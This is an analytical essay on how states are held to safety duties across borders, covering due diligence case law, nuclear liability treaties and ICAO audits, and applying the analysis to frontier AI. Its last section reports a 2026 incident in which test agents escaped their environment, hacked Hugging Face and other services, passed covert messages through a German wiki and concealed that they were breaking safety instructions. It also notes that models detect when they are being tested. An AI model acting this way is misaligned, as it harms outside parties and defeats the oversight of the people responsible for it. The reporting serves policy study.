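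The case was unusually easy because there was one source of fumes and two friendly governments had agreed in advance to accept the result. The governments in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 were less friendly. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albania refused to pay the damages and did not settle until 1992.

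The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in detail in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under its articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The articles cover both likely harm and very unlikely disasters, so they fit reactors well. A state must authorise dangerous activities in advance and consult the neighbours at risk, though they cannot veto the activity. In 2015 the commission's page on *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* still listed no treaty based on the articles.

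Argentina invoked the duty to prevent harm against Uruguay, which had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but that letting one of them open had not breached its duties to protect the river. That mill kept running. The European Society of International Law's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* finds the judgment ambiguous about whether a failure to follow procedure also breaches the duty to prevent harm.

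### Due diligence and the role of standards

The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice repeated that states must use all means reasonably available to them, but need not succeed. A country with a competent nuclear regulator may therefore suffer an accident without breaching the duty. Failing to have a competent regulator may itself be a breach, even if no accident occurs, although other states can claim compensation only for damage that the breach caused.

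The care the law requires depends on the danger, what the state knew or should have known, and its resources. The commission's commentary gives the example of a 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel that polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry with due diligence.

States have long disagreed about who sets the level of care. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to attack American merchant ships. Britain argued before an arbitration tribunal that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal was more persuaded by the stricter American definition, which required care in proportion to what was at stake, and Britain paid $15.5 million.

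An agreed technical standard gives judges something more precise to apply. The commission calls accepted international standards a necessary reference point for deciding whether a state's measures are suitable. In the pulp mills case, the court compared the mill with a European Commission document on best available techniques, which both sides treated as the industry standard although neither country is in Europe. The 2025 opinion says that even non-binding norms and recommended technical practices can help define due diligence. By this reasoning, failing to meet the IAEA's safety standards could count against a government even if it had never made them law.

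The opinion also gives states a legal reason to join a regime. The court considered that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests a state has substantially met its general duty to prevent harm. A state that stays out and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. Leaving a treaty does not remove the general duty. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* that the duty will still bind the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

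But a precise standard also helps anyone who wants to sue, so a government that expects to fall short has a reason to keep the standard vague. In the early 1990s, the United States opposed using the IAEA's standards even as a benchmark for reviews. Its officials gave reasons other than liability, and the record does not show whether liability also worried them. The court's opinion can't explain why states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because it came three decades after governments negotiated the convention and advisory opinions do not bind states.

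### Why nobody sued over Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a much better test of whether states expected to pay, because the damage abroad was large and the source of the fallout was clear. Yet no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Some governments, including Britain's, reserved the right to claim but never did, and compensated their own farmers instead.

Lawyers have offered several reasons why no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so no court could hear a claim without its consent. It was not a party to either of the main nuclear liability conventions. A claimant would also have had to prove a lack of due diligence when no binding international standard for reactors existed. Much of the loss came from food restrictions that the affected governments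 had imposed. These restrictions varied between countries, so the Soviet Union could have argued that they were stricter than necessary.

Governments also had political reasons not to bring claims. They wanted Soviet engineers to share information about the accident and to make similar reactors safer. Countries with their own reactors may not have wanted to set a precedent that others could later use against them. That concern fits Britain, Sweden and West Germany, but not Austria, which had no working reactor. For Austria, the lack of a court is probably a better explanation.

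An earlier accident suggests that a treaty would have made a difference. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Both countries belonged to a 1972 convention that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The cost was tiny compared with Chernobyl's, which must have made the claim easier to settle, but the convention also meant that Canada did not have to prove negligence.

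### The nuclear liability conventions

Treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents put the cost on companies rather than states. The two main ones are the Paris Convention of 1960, mostly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to states worldwide. Under both, victims need not prove fault, but they can claim only from the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims. The operator must carry insurance, and the country may cap the operator's liability.

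The caps started very low. The Vienna Convention let a country limit an operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 gold value. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to about $400 million for countries that accept it. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than a hundred times as much. (Japan belonged to none of the conventions in 2011, and its law set no cap.)

Membership is uneven too. The United States belongs to a separate convention on supplementary compensation but not to the Paris or Vienna convention, and China belongs to none of the three. Austria and Ireland, which have no nuclear power, have also stayed out. Staying out makes sense for countries that expect to be victims, because joining would limit what their citizens could claim and where.

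The nuclear liability conventions give governments little reason to adopt safety standards. An operator owes the same compensation whether or not its plant met the IAEA's guidance. Insurers may charge a safer plant less, but the cap on liability limits their possible losses, so they have less reason to offer a large discount. The conventions do make it easier for victims to get some compensation without a long dispute over fault. That was one of their purposes, along with protecting a young industry, especially its suppliers, from ruinous claims.

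### Does the duty cover AI?

Legal writers on AI mostly start from the same duty of due diligence. The online law journal Just Security has said that states arguably must take care when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to warnings from the heads of technology companies by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

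The word "arguably" is needed because, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, the commission took up due diligence as a general subject only in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity in her first report in April 2026.

The commission's 2001 articles may not cover AI at all. They apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, which must result from the nature of the activity and not from a later policy decision. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use them. By analogy, an AI agent that malfunctioned and damaged a foreign power grid would be closer to the accidental explosion, and an attack with AI would be closer to the use of the weapons.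 Even the malfunction might fall outside the articles, because software has no inherent explosive or poisonous properties.

### A system from one state, a user in another, damage in a third

Suppose a company in state A develops an AI system and sells access to it online. A user in state B has the system break into a power company's network in state C, and the blackout does serious damage. Neither government ordered the attack. C cannot hold A or B responsible for the user's crime itself, but the International Court of Justice held in the climate case that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private actors with due diligence. C would have to show that A or B had failed in this way.

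**Knowledge.** B probably did not know what the user was doing until C complained. If B then refused to investigate, C would have a fairly strong case under the *Corfu Channel* rule. A knew only that such systems can help attackers. That might be enough under the commission's articles, whose test is whether a state knew or should have known that an activity was dangerous. It would not be enough under a narrower 2021 view of cyber operations, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*. On that view, a state must actually know of the harm, the harm must be grave, and the state has no duty to monitor its networks.

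**Foreseeability.** A would find it harder to escape this test. The commission asks what a properly informed observer would have known, so A could hardly call the attack unforeseeable if the developer's own tests had shown that the system could break into networks. A also could not defend itself by saying it had never asked for the results, because states must take steps to find out which activities are dangerous. But a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, which would help A if the system had shown an ability that no reasonable test would have revealed.

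**Causation.** International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A could argue that the user would have switched to a similar system from another country, and that the user's decision to attack broke the causal link. C could partly answer this with the climate opinion, under which a state can still have to pay when its breach was only one of several causes. But to get compensation, C must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" link. Without one, it could at most win a ruling that A had broken its duty.

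**Control.** B can arrest the user and seize equipment, if its police have the skills. A can require the developer to check customers' identities, watch for attacks and cut off access. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, A's control would have ended on the day of release, and C would have to show that A should have prevented the release. The computers running the system may be in a fourth state. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet their duty by regulating cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. A provider's duties would grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm, and with how much the provider knows and controls.

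So C's best case against B begins only after C has complained, which may be after the damage. A had a better chance to prevent the attack, but C would find it harder to prove a case against A. The *Alabama* arbitration is C's most useful precedent, because Britain had to pay for damage that others did with a ship from a British yard. But American diplomats had warned Britain about that particular ship, and the two governments had agreed in a treaty which rules of diligence the tribunal should apply. C would have neither advantage. If states had already agreed on a safety standard for frontier AI, C could point to A's failure to enforce it. Without such a standard, A could say it had taken as much care as other governments.

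A stricter duty for A would have drawbacks. To catch one attacker, A might have to make its companies watch millions of customers abroad, including people other governments want to identify for bad reasons. Poorer countries could not supervise developers as closely as rich ones, and the law already holds them to a lower standard for that reason, so a developer could avoid close supervision by moving to one of them.

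C also needs somewhere to bring its claim. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so their governments have little reason to expect to pay compensation. C can restrict the system only within its own borders. When Indonesia banned the chatbot Grok over sexualised deepfakes, it could not compel action in other countries, according to another article in Just Security.

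The victims could sue the companies instead. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds similar gaps in compensation for cross-border harm. Copying the nuclear conventions would mean choosing one party to pay. A reactor has one operator, but the developer, the cloud provider, the business that built the agent and the user may each control part of an AI system. Most victims would have nothing to collect if only the user were liable, and a developer that was solely liable would have to pay for crimes it had tried to prevent.

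A treaty could settle who pays for cross-border harm from AI, as the 1972 convention did for satellites, but states would have to agree to it. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted strict liability for falling satellites when each launched many of them and either could have been the victim. A government would give up much more by accepting such liability for AI if its companies built most of the systems and it expected most claims to come from abroad.

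## What compliance data show about enforcement

Courts have seldom made a government pay for harm that its unsafe industries caused abroad. A government that neglects aviation safety has more to fear from ICAO's auditors, who can expose the neglect, and from foreign regulators, who can bar its airlines from their countries. Other governments can criticise the safety of a state's nuclear reactors but can rarely penalise it for ignoring the criticism.

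### What ICAO's auditors score

At ICAO's 1992 Assembly, delegates worried that some states seemed unable to supervise the safety of their own aviation. ICAO began its audit programme in January 1999, according to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. By the end of 2024, the programme had covered 187 of ICAO's 193 members, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

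The auditors examine how a government oversees aviation and do not inspect its airlines. They use a standard set of questions on subjects such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. A state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find the state satisfactory. Each question counts equally, so a missing procedure for keeping training records lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

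The average score of the 159 states in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69% in 2025.

The questions cover eight elements of oversight. Five cover what a state sets up: laws, detailed regulations, an aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover what it then does: licensing, surveillance (continuing inspection) and fixing the safety problems it finds. Between 2014 and 2024, the world's scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five elements but only 3.7 points on the other three. The table gives regional scores in per cent, and the overall figures are simple averages of the eight elements.

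| ICAO region | Overall, 2014 | Overall, 2024 | Laws, 2024 | Surveillance, 2024 | Fixing problems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 72 | 77 | 85 | 77 | 70 |
| Middle East | 65 | 75 | 84 | 68 | 61 |
| South America | 70 | 73 | 78 | 62 | 64 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 67 | 66 | 75 | 58 | 57 |
| Asia and Pacific | 61 | 66 | 69 | 63 | 57 |
| Western and Central Africa | 44 | 63 | 83 | 48 | 36 |
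| Eastern and Southern Africa | 42 | 61 | 74 | 46 | 38 |

Western and Central Africa now has almost the same score for laws as Europe, but about half Europe's score for fixing problems. A government can copy another country's aviation law in a few months, but inspections require trained staff. It must pay them every year, and they could often earn more at an airline. The scores cannot show whether the gap comes from poverty or from governments that want only to appear compliant.

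ICAO compared 89 repeat audits with earlier ones. Fifty states improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 got worse, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits improve oversight. But a state with an unusually bad result would probably do better the next time even if auditing had no effect, and ICAO chooses which states to visit partly by the progress they report. The 39 declines also show that oversight can get worse after an audit.

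Some scores are very old. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and postponed seven, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At 20 a year, it would need almost a decade to visit every member once. In the same publication, the new head of the audit programme says the programme needs to explore time limits for old results.

A significant safety concern is a separate and more urgent finding. ICAO issues one when a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a government might let an airline fly with invalid airworthiness certificates. A state with a good average score can still have a significant safety concern. ICAO gives the state a deadline to fix the problem and then publishes the concern, but other governments decide whether to restrict the state's airlines.

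### American ratings and European bans

In August 1992, before ICAO's audits began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to check whether countries whose airlines fly to the United States oversee those airlines to ICAO's standards. The programme rates each country's regulator rather than its airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Category 1 means that the country meets the standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones. Most of the countries rated in April 2025 were in Category 1, while Bangladesh was in Category 2.

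European governments acted after accidents killed their citizens. In 1996, a Turkish charter aircraft crashed off the Dominican Republic with 176 Europeans on board, and in January 2004 an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed at Sharm el-Sheikh with more than 130. At first each government made its own list of banned airlines. In 2005, an airline that some of them had banned flew to airports in neighbouring countries and took its passengers the rest of the way by bus, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). The countries that had imposed the ban also suffered retaliation against their own airlines. Another series of crashes that summer led the European Union to adopt a common list, which it first published in March 2006.

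By 9 June 2026, the EU's list of banned airlines had 154 entries (Euronews, 2026). Of these, 126 were airlines from 16 countries whose regulators the Commission considers inadequate. The rest were 22 Russian airlines and six individual carriers (The Local, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*, 2026). The Commission can also list airlines that never fly to Europe, to warn Europeans travelling elsewhere.

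The harm that foreign airlines did to Europeans gave European governments a reason to enforce ICAO's standards, but it gave the airlines' home governments little reason to comply until Europe threatened the airlines' access (*m* in the adoption condition). Port states put similar pressure on the owners of substandard oil tankers.

The European restrictions have had uneven results. The Commission's evaluation names five countries whose airlines had accidents in 2005 and later faced restrictions: Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan, Equatorial Guinea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Republic of the Congo. By June 2026, only Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan had left the list. Indonesia had a large airline industry that wanted to fly to Europe, and the European Union lifted its last restrictions there in 2018. That fits the idea that governments comply to gain access, but Indonesia could also afford more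 inspectors than the two Congos.

It is also hard to tell whether the bans raised African scores. Twelve of the 16 countries under a general European ban are in Africa, and the two sub-Saharan regions improved by about 19 points in ten years, far more than any other region. But they also started lowest, and their governments have set up regional bodies to share the work of oversight, so they might have improved without the bans. Nigeria was not under a general ban when its score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). That rise followed a visit to check the corrections Nigeria had made, and such a visit is more likely to raise a score than a new audit is.

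The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the EU air safety list a strong incentive for other countries to improve. The evidence came from documents, interviews, a survey, a public consultation and case studies of Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia. The evaluators chose those three because they had been on the list and had got off it. Studies of countries that got off the list can explain how a ban might work, but not how often it does. Most investigations ended without a ban, which the evaluation also counts as a sign of deterrence. Some of the countries investigated may have improved to avoid a ban, but others may never have been unsafe enough to warrant one.

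### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

Mexico is a clearer case because the FAA acted on a known date against a country with much access to lose. The FAA announced Mexico's downgrade to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, after an audit earlier that year (Broderick and Ranson, 2021, *FAA Announces Downgrade Of Mexico's Safety Rating*). Early reports blamed the Mexican regulator's weak legal powers, poor training and low pay (Airline Pilot Central, *Why Did FAA Downgrade Mexico's Aviation-Safety Rating?*). President López Obrador replied that Mexico was following international norms.

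The downgrade stopped Mexican airlines from expanding in their most important foreign market while travel was recovering from the pandemic, although it did not ground any of their aircraft. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, but they had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers, which damaged the partnership between Aeroméxico and Delta. The Mexican airlines' losses are hard to estimate because most were revenue from flights they could not schedule.

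Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 to strengthen the regulator, and the FAA restored Category 1 that September, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2023) reported. Mexico had the same treaty obligations before the downgrade, and its people faced the same danger of accidents. The main change was the loss of access, which therefore best explains the timing of the reform. It may not be the full explanation, because FAA specialists were also helping the Mexican regulator fix the problems. A country that wanted to comply but lacked expertise would have benefited from that help even without a penalty.

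The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating about four months later, but the improvements evidently did not last. Commercial pressure gives a government a strong reason to satisfy the next inspection, but less reason to keep paying for good oversight afterward.

The penalty also gave American airlines an advantage over their Mexican competitors. Mexico's decision to change its law suggests that at least some of the FAA's findings were right, but other governments still have a reason to distrust ratings from a country whose airlines gain from a downgrade. ICAO's audits are less open to that suspicion, though ICAO cannot close a market.

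### Whether enforcement reduces accidents

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) compared states' compliance with ICAO standards to their aviation fatality rates. Using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, it found that fatality rates were associated with compliance, and also with national income and population. Rich countries can afford good inspectors, newer aircraft and better airports, so the result does not prove that compliance itself saved lives.

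Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 in *Flying safe* (2025). They focused mainly on the quality of airlines' directors and chief executives, but also found better safety records in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. Neither study tested the effect of an American rating or a European ban, so neither shows how many accidents such a penalty prevents.

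A direct test of whether penalties improve safety would compare penalised countries, before and after the penalty, with similar countries that were not penalised. Fatal accidents are too rare for this to work well. ICAO counted only four in 2025 on 38 million scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would have one fatal accident about every 90 years. A country five times as dangerous would still have only one about every 18 years, so a two-year downgrade could halve its risk without visibly changing its accident record.

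Death counts do not help measure enforcement. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Accident data are also least complete where oversight is weakest. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper about a database of aviation accidents, cites an ICAO working paper that found that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had published final reports, partly because some states lacked the capacity to investigate them.

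Audit scores change more often than accident records, so they are a more practical measure of whether penalties work. But the Commission uses ICAO's audits to decide which countries to investigate. The countries it bans therefore tend to start with low scores and have the most room to improve. A country may also raise its score because it takes ICAO's standards seriously, because it wants to avoid a European ban, or both. A state with a high score may be one that would have met the standard anyway, as in the objection by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

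### Russia after it lost access

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The United States, the European Union and other governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and sanctions required Western companies to end the leases. Russia kept most of the aircraft and put them on its own register, although many were still registered in Bermuda or another country.

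The Chicago Convention bars an aircraft from being validly registered in two states, so that it is clear which government is responsible for its airworthiness. According to The Insider, Russia cancelled the agreement under which Bermuda shared responsibility for overseeing airworthiness, and automatically extended the aircraft's certificates until the end of 2022. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News in Brief* reported that the European Union added 20 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List in April 2022, bringing the total to 21.

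ICAO's Council called on Russia to end its breaches of the convention immediately. On 15 June 2022, ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern and gave Russia 90 days to resolve it. Russia did not resolve it to ICAO's satisfaction, so ICAO made the concern public in September with a red flag on its website. Weeks later, ICAO's members voted Russia off the Council. Russia tried to return in 2025 but did not get enough votes, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*.

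Russia says the finding was political. In a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), it points out that it scored 80.69% in its last full audit, in 2014 and 2015, and that ICAO did not visit again before issuing the concern. It also cites an accident rate of 1.6 per million departures for 2020 to 2024, below the world average of 2.0. The score is too old to be strong evidence about aircraft that Russia took over in 2022, and the accident rate includes two years before the change. Neither figure is relevant to the legal objection to dual registration.

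The adoption condition helps explain why Russia did not correct the aircraft registrations. Doing so would have meant returning or paying for aircraft that made up a large part of its airlines' fleet. European and North American governments had already closed their airspace to Russia because of the war, so correcting the registrations would not have restored access, and Russia had little left to lose there from ICAO's red flag.

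Russian airlines could still fly to countries such as Turkey and China, but a leasing company might try to have its aircraft seized there. In 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap, an Irish leasing company, about $645 million for 17 aircraft and some spare engines that Aeroflot and its subsidiary had been using. Payments like this reduced the risk of seizure, which suggests that the remaining access to foreign routes still had some influence on Russian conduct. Russia also kept campaigning for its Council seat and against the red flag, so it evidently cared about its standing in ICAO, though not enough to give up the aircraft.

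### Nuclear reviews without a market penalty

The Convention on Nuclear Safety produces national reports, which the parties discuss at review meetings, but no score comparable to ICAO's. Roughly nine in ten parties have attended recent meetings, and the absentees have mostly been states without nuclear plants. The parties cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic, so they held none between 2017 and 2023. High attendance means governments are willing to discuss their reactors, but it does not measure how safe those reactors are.

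States have also made wide use of the IAEA's voluntary reviews. Since the 1980s, the agency has sent more than 200 teams to examine how nuclear plants operate, and since 2006 it has sent more than 100 to examine national regulators. China, India and the United States, which rejected compulsory reviews after Fukushima, have all invited IAEA teams to review their regulators. They evidently objected to losing control over the reviews rather than to foreign experts as such. A government that invites a team can choose the date and decide what to do about the findings.

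Japan's experience shows that a review may achieve little. An IAEA team examined its regulatory system in 2007 and recommended that it clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan did not reorganise them until after the Fukushima accident four years later. In aviation, the United States could have barred a country's airlines from adding routes there if their regulator had similar faults.

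European Union law requires members to invite an international review of their nuclear regulator at least once every ten years, and the Commission can take governments to court if they refuse. Governments accepted this duty as part of a union that also gives them a common market and many other benefits, so their acceptance is poor evidence that states would accept the same duty in a treaty about nuclear safety alone.

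In 2024, Iran was the only UN member with an operating nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, that had not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The plant is closer to Kuwait City than to Tehran, and the Arab states of the Gulf have repeatedly urged Iran to join, but they have no equivalent of the routes and landing rights that states can withhold in aviation. Russia, which built the plant and supplies its fuel, had far more influence. It required Iran to return the spent fuel, so that Iran could not extract plutonium for weapons, but did not make the sale depend on joining the safety convention. Taiwan also ran reactors outside the convention until May 2025, because the convention's parties do not recognise it as a state.

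Lithuania came closest to imposing a market penalty on a reactor. Its capital, Vilnius, is about 50 kilometres from the Astravets nuclear plant in Belarus, which Lithuania considers unsafe. In 2017 its parliament passed a law to keep the plant's electricity out of the Lithuanian market, and commercial imports from Belarus stopped when the first reactor began producing power in November 2020. Belarus let European experts review the plant's safety tests in 2018, but it still connected a second reactor in 2023. It did not need Lithuanian customers to keep the plant running because it could use the electricity at home.

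## Which frontier AI harms cross borders

Lithuania knew which reactor it feared and who ran it, but a government worried about foreign AI may not know which system to fear or who operates it. Whether AI gives states a mutual stake in safety depends on how much harm crosses borders and whether a safety standard in the developer's state would reduce it. Foreign governments would have no reason to ask for a standard that made no difference outside that state.

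### Two scientific assessments

Two international groups of scientists assessed the evidence in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers only risks from the most capable systems. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published a *Preliminary Report* that also covers AI's benefits and its effects on work, culture and human rights.

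The two reports agree on most points that matter for cross-border harm. Both find that attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and that safety tests are becoming less reliable because systems can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Both warn that AI is changing faster than evidence about its risks can be gathered, so governments that wait for proof may act too late. The reports are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one report's group and co-chairs the other's, and at least two other scientists worked on both.

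There is more dispute about the worst outcomes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish documented harms from uncertain but potentially severe ones. The UN panel's report says the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophe, but the panel does not expect every member to endorse every point. The co-chairs were blunter in its 1 July press release. Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, and the journalist Maria Ressa called the risks to "our species" too high.

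### Agents outside their operator's control

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. In July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, and its website hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The break-in is the main documented case of agents harming outsiders without being told to.

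OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant to keep them off the internet, and it left out some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks got out and searched other companies' systems for the answers. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

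The main facts took two months to come out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handle a related security problem in July do not grasp their significance |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
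| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and its staff connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation |
| Early September | Outside researchers report that OpenAI agents left thousands of edits on a German-language wiki in May and June |
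| Mid-September | Outside investigators report that agents had probed Hugging Face weeks before the breach |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had told law enforcement but did not know whether the attacker had used a tricked commercial model or one that anyone could download. The answer came only from OpenAI's records. When OpenAI (2026) came forward, it did not say what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside, as The Record pointed out. Fortune (2026) found that outsiders needed more details from both companies to understand the attack. Foreign governments were in much the same position. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed OpenAI's statement that the agents had affected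 more outside services than it first reported. Independent investigators provided the evidence that agents had probed Hugging Face earlier, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. If they had, the damage could have spread to users in many countries.

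The main victims of the breach were American companies, so it is better evidence that agents can harm strangers than that they have seriously harmed foreign countries. The clearest foreign case did much less damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a site for programmers, and says nobody traced the edits until late August. A German news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* says the agents used the site to pass information to one another. This was a nuisance for the people who run the wiki, but agents in an American company's experiment had used their site for weeks without anyone telling them.

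OpenAI and other organisations have had other lapses. The day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI said it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major escapes in 2026, one of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Such accidents can therefore happen even when a government runs the tests.

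### What the UN panel concluded, and its critics

The UN panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September, is about the breach. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's summary for the press, Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

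The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. People were able to stop these agents, but the panel warned that the same safeguards may fail against later, more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

It also concluded that failures can cross national borders, that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The last point is the most useful for an international agreement, because sharing incident reports places little burden on participants and helps them all, much as early notification of nuclear accidents did under the 1986 convention. The panel reviewed practices from aviation and nuclear power as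 options but did not recommend any.

Critics think the panel drew the wrong lesson. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Techdirt also objects to the word "rogue", which makes software sound like a person. The panel's first lesson was also about ordinary negligence, so the two sides disagree mostly about the future. The critics' view implies that existing security practice and liability would prevent most such accidents, while the panel's view implies that these will stop being enough.

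On either view, a standard in the United States would have reduced the harm in July. Better isolation and closer monitoring of the tests could have prevented the breach or ended it sooner. OpenAI said afterwards that it was imposing stricter controls and accepting slower research as a result. For a company with competitors, slower research is a large part of *c* in the adoption condition. But a standard that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the prototype. It would have had to cover what companies do with models internally, where a foreign government has no customers to protect and nothing to inspect.

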